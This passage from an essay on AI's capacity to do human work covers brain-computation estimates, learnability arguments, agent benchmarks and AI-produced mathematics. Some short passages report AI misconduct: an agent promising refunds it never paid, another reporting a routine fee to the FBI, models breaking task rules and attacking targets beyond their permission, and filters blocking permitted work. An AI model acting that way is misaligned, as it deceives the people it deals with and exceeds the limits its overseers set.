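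The same reasoning applies to a planet that stays habitable for a limited time. Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21% of the planets where intelligence evolved would have produced it as early as Earth did, and more steps would lower that share. Shulman and Bostrom infer that evolution probably took at most one hard step in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees split. Even one would be a problem for the argument that machines can reproduce human skills if that step enabled people to do science.

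They conclude that evolution still gives some support to the feasibility of human-level AI. They also show that people couldn't simply rerun evolution on a computer. They estimate that the animals alive at one time have about 10²⁵ neurons in total. To simulate a billion years of this neural activity in one year, with a very simple model that takes 1,000 operations a second for each neuron, a computer would have to perform 10³⁷ operations a second. Cruder and finer models give a range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶, and they thought that even a century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap.

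Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, such as its long contest between parasites and immune systems. But Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. The argument therefore depends on people being much better than blind evolution at finding designs, and evolution is not evidence that they are.

### How much computation a brain does

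If matching one brain required as much computing as rerunning evolution, the argument from the brain would have no practical importance. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated the amount for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He measured it in floating point operations, which are single additions, multiplications and the like, and used four methods:

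- **Mechanism.** Estimate how much computation it takes to model the brain's parts in enough detail to match its performance. If signals cross the brain's synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times a second, and each crossing takes 1 to 100 operations to model, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.
- **Function.** Take a part of the brain whose job computers can already roughly do, such as the retina or part of the visual system, and scale up to the whole brain.
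- **Physical limits.** Work out the most computation that the brain's energy supply would allow. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough to erase fewer than 10²² bits a second.
- **Communication.** Use the amount of information that moves around the brain as a clue to how much it computes.

Carlsmith gives most weight to the first method. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second is enough, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that the task requires more than 10²¹. He warns that he is not a neuroscientist, that there is no consensus, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

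His central figure is at least 100,000 times lower than the one Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used in their sceptical forecast. If his figure is enough, the cost disadvantage they estimated for computers disappears.

A training run's total operations are easier to compare with those a brain performs over a lifetime than with those it performs in a second. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in thirty years. Developers rarely publish figures for their largest models, but outsiders estimate that the biggest training runs of 2025 used a few times 10²⁶ operations, which is a few hundred times as many. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, those runs used only a few times as many operations as it performs in thirty years. At 10²¹ operations a second, the brain would perform thousands of times more than the runs used.

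A machine might not need as much computation as the brain uses. A pocket calculator does long division with a tiny fraction of the computation in a schoolchild's head, and there may be similarly efficient ways to do other tasks. Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough, which is easier to establish than the minimum needed.

Matching the brain's computing speed is not enough to reproduce human skills. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, well above Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, but nobody knew how to make it do an accountant's job. A computer also has to store enough information and move it quickly enough. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the connections in his simulated brain, so he had to regenerate them at every step of the simulation.

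Training a system takes far more computation than running it. One image-recognition network needed about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture, but about 10¹⁹ to learn how. So hardware that could run a human-level system might be far too weak to train one. Still, the estimates make it unlikely that the amount of computation required rules out human-level machines, so the remaining problem is finding the software.

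### Skills that nobody programmed

In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". For a long time this described the limits of automation well. A programmer can write down every step of calculating wages, but people can't write down how they recognise a friend's face or keep a bicycle upright.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. The economist David Autor later named this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain why computers had taken over bookkeeping sooner than cleaning or hairdressing.

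In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus made the related argument against early AI that skilled people don't apply rules, even unconsciously. On his account, an experienced driver sees that a gap is too small and slows down because she has a body and has spent years using it in real traffic. He argued that a list of rules would always leave out something about the situation, and that rules for applying those rules would also be incomplete.

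Turing agreed in 1950 that nobody could write rules of conduct for every situation, such as a traffic light that shows red and green together. But he distinguished rules that a person consciously follows from laws that govern how the person's body behaves. A brain could obey physical laws without containing a list of rules for conduct. Chalmers similarly replies to Dreyfus that if skill comes from processes below the level of symbols and rules, engineers can try to build machines that use such processes.

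Turing also suggested how to make a machine that could pass as a person in typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish the program. He thought it would be quicker to build a simple "child machine" and teach it. The teacher would often know very little about what was happening inside the machine, but could still judge whether it had learned.

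In rough outline, modern machine learning trains a neural network, which has a very large number of adjustable settings and at first gives answers that are close to random. A training program compares each answer with an example or a score, then changes the settings slightly to improve later answers. After enough repetitions, the network can do the task. Carlsmith notes that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way from about five million games against itself. Its programmers supplied the rules but no strategy.

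With other data, versions of the same method have produced systems that recognise faces, translate, write computer programs and predict the shapes of proteins. Nobody had to state the knowledge behind these skills. This is strong evidence against the idea that a machine can have only the skills its builders can describe, and it removes the main reason for thinking that machines cannot acquire tacit knowledge.

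Machine learning solves only part of Polanyi's paradox, because a program must have something to learn from. It can learn Go from the score and translation from the millions of pages translators have left. A mechanic who can feel that a bolt is about to shear usually leaves no record of what he felt. To learn this, a machine might need sensors in the mechanic's tools or thousands of bolts to break. Dreyfus's point about the body remains relevant because some skills may require a robot and a great deal of practice.

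Sometimes people also can't say what counts as doing the job well. An experienced head teacher may know that a school is getting worse before any exam result shows it. Training needs a measure of success, and if the measure misses what she notices, the system will learn to score well on the wrong thing. A better measure, such as how the pupils' lives turn out, could take twenty years to obtain.

### A proof that learning cannot work

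In 2024, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues published a proof that they thought ruled out creating human-like AI through learning. They claimed that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could solve large cases.

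They imagined an engineer with a supply of examples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person did in it. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves appropriately a little more often than chance. In symbols, the program *A* must satisfy

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *s* is a situation of size *n*, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains those appropriate in *s*. The fraction is the success rate of choosing a behaviour at random. The margin ε(*n*) can be very small, as long as it doesn't shrink too quickly as *n* grows. The engineer's method also doesn't have to work every time. If a task this easy is intractable, building a machine that behaves appropriately most of the time should be hopeless.

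The proof connects this task to one that computer scientists regard as intractable. Suppose you have a set of examples, each labeled 0 or 1. You know that either a short program can get every label right or no short program can do noticeably better than flipping a coin, and you have to find out which. If the engineer had a fast way to learn, you could use it on these examples and check whether the resulting program beat chance. That would solve the intractable problem quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the engineer cannot have such a method.

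Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof implicitly changes the task. The engineer needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof assumes that her method works on any data a computer can generate quickly, including data designed to be unlearnable, such as the output of a cryptographic function. Human behaviour is much more orderly than such data. For example, someone playing chess almost always makes legal moves.

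Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so learning to label these photographs should also be intractable, but a neural network had learned to do it well by 2012. By the same reasoning, learning to tell which pictures are darker than average grey would be intractable, although that task is trivial.

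This objection seems decisive against the proof as published. Hard general problems often have easy cases. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes a similar situation in mathematics. Finding proofs is provably hard as a general problem with infinitely many cases, but computers have still found some new proofs.

The proof might be repaired if some human behaviour really is unlearnable. For example, people can follow complicated algorithms with pen and paper, and some algorithms produce outputs that nobody could learn to predict from examples. Guerzhoy replies that the data might include the intermediate steps, which would make learning easier, and that code for most such algorithms probably exists already. At work, a machine could also run the algorithm instead of learning to predict its output. A bank's computer, for instance, can encrypt messages itself,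 so it doesn't need to guess what an employee with a secret key would have written.

Any learning method also favours some patterns over others, which computer scientists call its inductive bias. The networks that learned ImageNet had a structure suited to pictures, and a method for learning human skills would need a structure suited to those skills. Children show that at least one such structure exists, because they learn to talk and use tools from limited experience. But their brains come from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so it matters here too how lucky evolution was, which is still unknown. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved machines can't learn to behave like people.

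### Cost, date and method

Despite the objections, there is a strong case that some machine could have human skills, but it doesn't settle when. When Chalmers wrote that AI would come "before long", he meant within centuries. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, although he thought it more likely than not by 2100. Turing expected that by about 2000 a computer with a memory of roughly 10⁹ binary digits would be mistaken for a person at least 30% of the time after five minutes of typed questions. By then an ordinary home computer had more storage than that, but no program could reliably pass as a person that often.

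The cost of reproducing a skill depends on the method. Copying the brain closely has the strongest case for working for every mental skill, because the brain is a working example, but the computation might cost a million times more if it takes 10²¹ operations a second than if it takes 10¹⁵. Machine learning has already produced many skills cheaply, but nobody has shown that it can produce all of them. If machine learning never produced the ability to diagnose faults in old buildings, for instance, a machine might still do so by emulating a surveyor's brain, though this could cost far more than employing the surveyor.

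## How much paid work AI systems can do now

Estimates of how much paid computer work AI systems can do now depend heavily on the test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 matched or beat a professional in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, which tests office tasks such as writing a report or building a spreadsheet. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the same model matched the professional only 6.3% of the time on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which tests whole freelance projects.

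### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of AI agents is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation works it out:

1. METR pays people to do the tasks and times them. They are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. For a few tasks without reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates.
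2. An AI agent tries each of more than a hundred tasks six times. Software scores the results, and people review any run in which the agent may have cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a person.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve uses the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. It has the form

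*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures give a β of about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. If the same curve held for very short tasks, Opus 4.5 would reach 95% reliability only on tasks that take a person about two minutes. Nobody has checked this, because measuring very high reliability would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

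The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, if they finish it at all. The 50% is a success rate across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

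Horizons have grown fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts the horizon at about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The paper that introduced the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

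METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It has few tasks that long, and an agent that succeeds at nearly everything leaves too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. A handful of results can move the estimate by many hours. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 already had a range of 5 to 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

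The 80% horizon for the same early version of Mythos is only 3.1 hours, which leaves more room for measurement. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability, which he regards as the main weakness of these systems. This is a fair objection to reading 16 hours as two days of dependable work, but it is weaker against the trend, because METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates.

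### Clean tasks and messy work

A larger problem with time horizons is that they are measured on tasks tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and answers that software can score. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to other differences that METR acknowledges. None of the tasks involves dealing with another agent, and few involve a limited resource that must be used carefully or a single mistake that can't be undone, such as sending a client the wrong contract.

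The people METR times know little about the project when they start, and METR compares them to new hires or outside contractors. Someone who has maintained a program for three years might take ten minutes to fix a fault that takes a newcomer two hours, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might replace only ten minutes of that person's work. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when software checked it.

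In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that horizons on real research work are far shorter than METR's benchmark implies. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. These data are closer to actual work than METR's tasks but harder to interpret, because staff may give agents more difficult tasks as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

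### Tests made from paid work

OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025 to cover a wider range of office work. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A model receives the instructions and any files, and produces one piece of work. Other professionals then compare it with a human expert's version without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, winning or tying 47.6% of the comparisons. Less than a year later, GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9%.

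OpenAI has since made a successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check this result because the test is private to OpenAI.

Newer models don't always do better at this kind of work. On its adapted version of GDPval, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Astra would lose about 56% of direct comparisons with Sol. Astra may have stopped working too soon, since it took only 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for two Claude models.

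Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is much harder than GDPval. It describes 240 projects that freelancers on the website Upwork had completed, including product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost 200 dollars. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

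When the test came out in late 2025, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of projects. Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded at 15.8%. Many of the failed projects look good at first. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were still unprofessional. GPT-5.5 was asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. It produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture should have come from was crude and misshapen.

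Scores were also low on a test from late 2026. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose 11 fields in which they expect AI to earn the most money, including chip design, finance, law and software. Agents had up to eight hours for each task, and in finance they had to find the facts they needed among thousands of files. The best model scored 12%. That model was Claude Opus 5.5, and every model scored zero in law, according to an article on a Turkish technology site (Tamindir, *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, 2026).

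Safety filters lowered some of the GDPx scores by stopping models from working on cybersecurity or biology, so a model's total score reflects both its abilities and its developer's restrictions. The filters don't explain the zeros in law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) added newer models later in November, and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first.

The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*), even though two of them lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. An employer's own standard is a useful test because it is close to the decision a firm makes, but one small research organisation is not typical of employers.

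### Finishing a task and getting part of it right

OSWorld tests whether an agent can operate ordinary desktop programs. In the first version, from 2024, the best model completed about 12% of the tasks, while people completed about 72%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that its model scored 72.6% on a newer version, OSWorld 2.0, counting only the tasks that work without internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took nearly twice as long.

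The two figures near 72% measure different things, so they don't show that Astra has caught up with people. The new tasks are different, and Astra's score includes credit for partly finished work. Suppose every task is an expense claim with four parts: find the receipts, add them up, fill in the form and submit it. An agent that always does the first three but never submits the form gets 75% partial credit without completing a single claim. An agent that completes three quarters of the claims and does nothing on the rest gets the same score but is far more useful.

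Partial credit can show progress long before an agent finishes any task, and a person may be glad to receive work that is three quarters done. But for an economy to grow without people, agents would have to finish the work themselves.

### Running a business

*Vending-Bench*, a 2025 test from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, measures whether an agent can keep a job going, which a single report or spreadsheet doesn't show. The agent starts a simulated vending-machine business with 500 dollars, orders stock, sets prices and pays a small daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about 2,200 dollars on average, while the one person who tried it finished with 844 dollars. But the model's results varied widely, and in one run it sold nothing. Some agents misread a delivery date, concluded that the business had failed and never recovered. One tried to report the daily fee to the FBI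 as a crime.

The second version of the simulation lasts a year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 5,500 dollars in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about 8,000 dollars in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around 63,000 dollars. Opus 4.6 raised its profit partly by promising refunds that it never paid, so better management does not fully explain its higher balance.

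Anthropic and Andon Labs also had a Claude model run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It found suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked, and lost money. In a second trial later that year, newer models with better tools mostly made a profit. People still had to stock the shelves and sometimes step in when customers talked the models into bad deals.

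### Why the scores disagree

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval but only 6.3% on the RLI. In both tests, people compared its work with a professional's, and ties counted as successes. Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of work tested. GDPval consists largely of documents, slides and spreadsheets, while RLI projects often require specialist programs for 3D design, video or sound, and several files that must fit together.

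RLI projects that take people longer don't seem to be harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long freelancers had taken to complete them and found that AI was no less successful on the longer ones. For example, a person can transcribe a short piece of music fairly quickly, but current models can't do it well. Those models can produce digital art in minutes that takes a person hours. Human time is therefore a poor guide to difficulty across remote work in general, although it is a good one in programming.

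The choice of tasks also affects the results. GDPx leaves out government, property and insurance, and focuses on fields that challenge the best models. GDPval covers common occupations. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used a still broader sample of more than 6,000 job tasks that language models can do as text, with over 60,000 ratings from experienced workers. It found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. The sample can't show whether this also holds for work with video, drawings or complicated software.

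*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that even a perfect score on GDPval, the RLI and a similar test would not show that AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. Someone has already decided what work is worth doing, written the instructions and collected the files. The RLI also leaves out projects that require talking to the client, which is how many freelancers find out what the client wants.

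### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an agent handles an insurance claim in ten steps and gets each step right 95% of the time. If every step has to be right and the errors are independent, the agent has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of handling the claim correctly. With 100 such steps, the chance would be about 0.6%. To handle the ten-step claim correctly 95% of the time, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

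Checking and retrying can change this a great deal. The figures below assume that a second attempt has the same 95% chance of success per step as the first, and that the checker never rejects correct work.

| What happens after a mistake | Chance of a correct claim |
|---|---|
| Nobody notices | 60% |
| A check at the end catches it, and the agent redoes the whole claim once | 84% |
| A check after each step catches 80% of mistakes, and the agent redoes the step once | 89% |
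| A check after each step catches every mistake, and the agent redoes the step once | 98% |

Checking each step also saves work, because redoing only the failed step adds about half a step to the average claim, while redoing the whole claim adds about four steps.

But agents repeat some mistakes on every attempt. GPT-5 failed all six attempts at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, and a seventh would probably have failed too. If the insurance agent always repeated half of its mistakes, even a perfect check after each step would raise its success rate only to 77%. The check would still be valuable because the firm would know which claims to give to a person. But it can't help with steps that nobody can undo, such as paying the wrong customer.

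Opus 4.5's time horizons suggest that failure depends on more than the length of a task. If an agent had the same small chance of failing in every minute's worth of human work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. The agent failed at some short tasks more often than it would have at a constant failure rate, presumably because they required something it couldn't do.

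Checking AI agents' work can be as hard to automate as the work itself. The Center for AI Safety improved results on RLI projects by adding a second agent that reviewed each project as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. This helped because agents tend to overrate their own work. But when the Center tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. To catch the fake bathroom picture, for example, the judge would have had to open the 3D model and inspect it. Programs are easier to check, because programmers can often run them and see whether they work.

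Retrying and checking also cost money. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to 150 dollars per RLI project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each acceptable project would have cost about 950 dollars, not counting pay for a person to find the acceptable ones. Clients had paid an average of 633 dollars per project. The real cost per success was probably lower than 950 dollars, because most attempts stayed under the limit.

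### Skills that are still missing

People usually get better at a job by doing it. A new bookkeeper learns which supplier always sends the wrong invoice and which manager must approve it. A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed after training, so it doesn't retain such lessons the way a person does. It can use instructions and notes, but someone has to store them and give it the right ones next time. METR's comparison with new hires suggests that this limitation matters a lot, because its tasks leave out most of what makes an experienced employee valuable.

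Models have become much better at learning within a single session. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules by trying things. OpenAI reports scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, using software settings it chose for Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured 62.7% for Astra with its standard setup. Even 62.7% is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that a model could reliably use what it learned in one month the next.

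A closely related weakness is the lack of durable memory. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compared models with a well-educated adult on ten kinds of mental ability, and gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storing new long-term memories. A model can work only with the text in its limited context window. When a long job fills the window, the usual remedy is to replace earlier text with a summary. OpenAI notes that each summary can lose details, such as why an attempted fix failed, so an agent may try the same fix again.

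OpenAI introduced an experimental feature with Astra that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier work after the context window fills. Astra also scored 96.3% on the longest version of a test of finding details in very long texts, up from its predecessor's 73.8%. Both are signs of progress on keeping information. But finding a detail on request doesn't test whether a model notices that an old fact matters now or is out of date, which a good memory also requires.

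More memory alone may not keep an agent from breaking down. In the first *Vending-Bench* trials, breakdowns had no clear connection to when the context window filled up. Agents that misread a delivery date often had the relevant information, but they based later decisions on the mistake instead of questioning it.

Current agents also have trouble working out what someone wants and staying within the rules. Zvi's review of GPT-6.2 Astra, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user asked for. This is one commentator's assessment, based partly on other users' comments. The evidence on rules is firmer. In GDPx, Tamindir reports that models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials.

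OpenAI also reports improvement here. It tested whether a model with permission to attack one target would also attack others. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The GDPx result came two months later and covered several models and many kinds of rules, so an agent may learn to respect one important limit and still ignore others.

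## Whether AI systems can innovate

The tests of office work and programming mostly measure how well AI systems do things that people already know how to do. An economy that did only those things might grow for a while by building more machines of the same kinds, but it would gradually run out of good ore, good sites for power stations and buyers for another identical car. Lasting growth needs better methods and new products. Ideas are also cheaper to spread than machines. Each new solar factory needs its own furnaces, but all of them can use the same recipe for a cheaper cell.

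This makes innovation the skill that matters most for lasting growth. Innovation means finding new knowledge or methods and bringing them into use. It has four parts, often done by different people: choosing a problem, solving it, judging whether the solution is right and worth having, and bringing it into use. At a battery company, a director decides that the batteries charge too slowly, a chemist finds a coating that fixes this, a second laboratory checks her measurements, and engineers spend three years learning to coat a million batteries. A system that could do only the chemist's part would be valuable, but the company would still need people for the other three.

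Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) uses the name PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for AI that could take over essentially all the work people now do to make science and technology advance faster. PASTA could be one system or many, with some writing papers, some designing factories, some looking for errors and some managing the rest.

Karnofsky thinks the number of human minds, which grows slowly, now limits innovation. PASTA systems could copy themselves, and some of their ideas would make it cheaper to run more copies, which would produce more ideas. He considers PASTA narrower than AGI because it would not need to do every human job. His definition doesn't specify how much faster science would go, so it would include a system that replaced every scientist and sped up research by only 5%.

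### Solving problems that people have posed

The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where problems have exact statements and a computer can check a proof. Much of it concerns the Erdős problems, more than a thousand questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left in papers and letters. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. The model had only found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems, had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Later, a team of mathematicians tried a Gemini model on about 700 Erdős problems. They got 13 solutions and considered one mildly interesting, according to *Automating AI Research* by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

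Some Erdős problems are open only because few people have tried them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a harder test made from 68 of the 652 problems still unsolved in August 2026. Bloom picked them for difficulty and interest, requiring that a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. One problem is to find the fewest colours needed to paint an infinite flat surface so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians knew the answer was five, six or seven, but not which.

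Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 math problems and that four other models solved none. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours, a library of older papers and no internet access. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets. It solved five problems in total, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved problem, and most of that money went on failed attempts. Astra solved two of the five every time it tried, never for more than $271. It also made 172 attempts at the problems it didn't solve. Retrying therefore did little for most of the problems it couldn't solve reliably.

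The requirement to use Lean probably lowers the scores. An OpenAI model had earlier disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a full proof of a deep result that the paper could cite. A model might therefore find a proof but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the results page of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from one release by OpenAI on 6 October. The company had given about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, and it published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 of the problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a manuscript that claims five colours are not enough for the painting problem.

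*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that 63% of the 372 results are full solutions, which cover about 6% of the problems posed. Another 27% solve special cases. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which the paper values very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If most of the proofs hold, this is an extraordinary success rate, since many mathematicians would be glad to solve one such problem in a year.

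Outsiders can't tell how much help the model had, though, because OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results. It also hasn't released the thousands of problems the model failed on, which would show what kinds are still too hard for it.

### Whether a result is right and worth having

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. One contained a sign error that broke its main argument, and the other two relied on it. The company revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). About 42% of the results came with a full Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious. He worries most about the results without a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI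 publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

Even a Lean proof leaves people something to check. The computer confirms that the code proves the statement written in Lean, but that statement might differ from the question mathematicians care about, for example by leaving out a condition. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. (In Epoch's test, people had reviewed the statements beforehand, which is one reason to trust its smaller numbers more.)

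The code may also differ from the accompanying paper. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. The result may well be true, but people who study the paper would be learning a different argument from the one the computer checked.

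AI systems have become good at this kind of checking. In September 2026, a group of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of code, and two months later Anthropic said it could do the same in 30 hours. The start-up Axiom Math translated the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which fills tens of thousands of pages and which no one person had fully understood. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Axiom found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process, and that independent experts were satisfied with its work. This is good evidence that AI systems can judge whether a mathematical result is right, sometimes better than the human reviewers who let those errors through.

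There is much less evidence that AI systems can judge whether a result is worth having. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of OpenAI's manuscripts in his field and thought only seven were relevant. Epoch relies on mathematicians' opinions to rank the problems in another of its tests by importance. Ninety of OpenAI's results concern problems on a list of the 500 most important in mathematics, but AI systems made that list, as Leech and colleagues point out. Checking how good the ranking is would require comparing it with mathematicians' judgement.

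It's also hard to value a proof that nobody understands. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many practical problems, no fast method can find even slightly better approximate answers than existing methods do. The manuscript has a Lean proof, but the day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the manuscript impossible to read without help from an AI system.

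### Old ideas in new combinations

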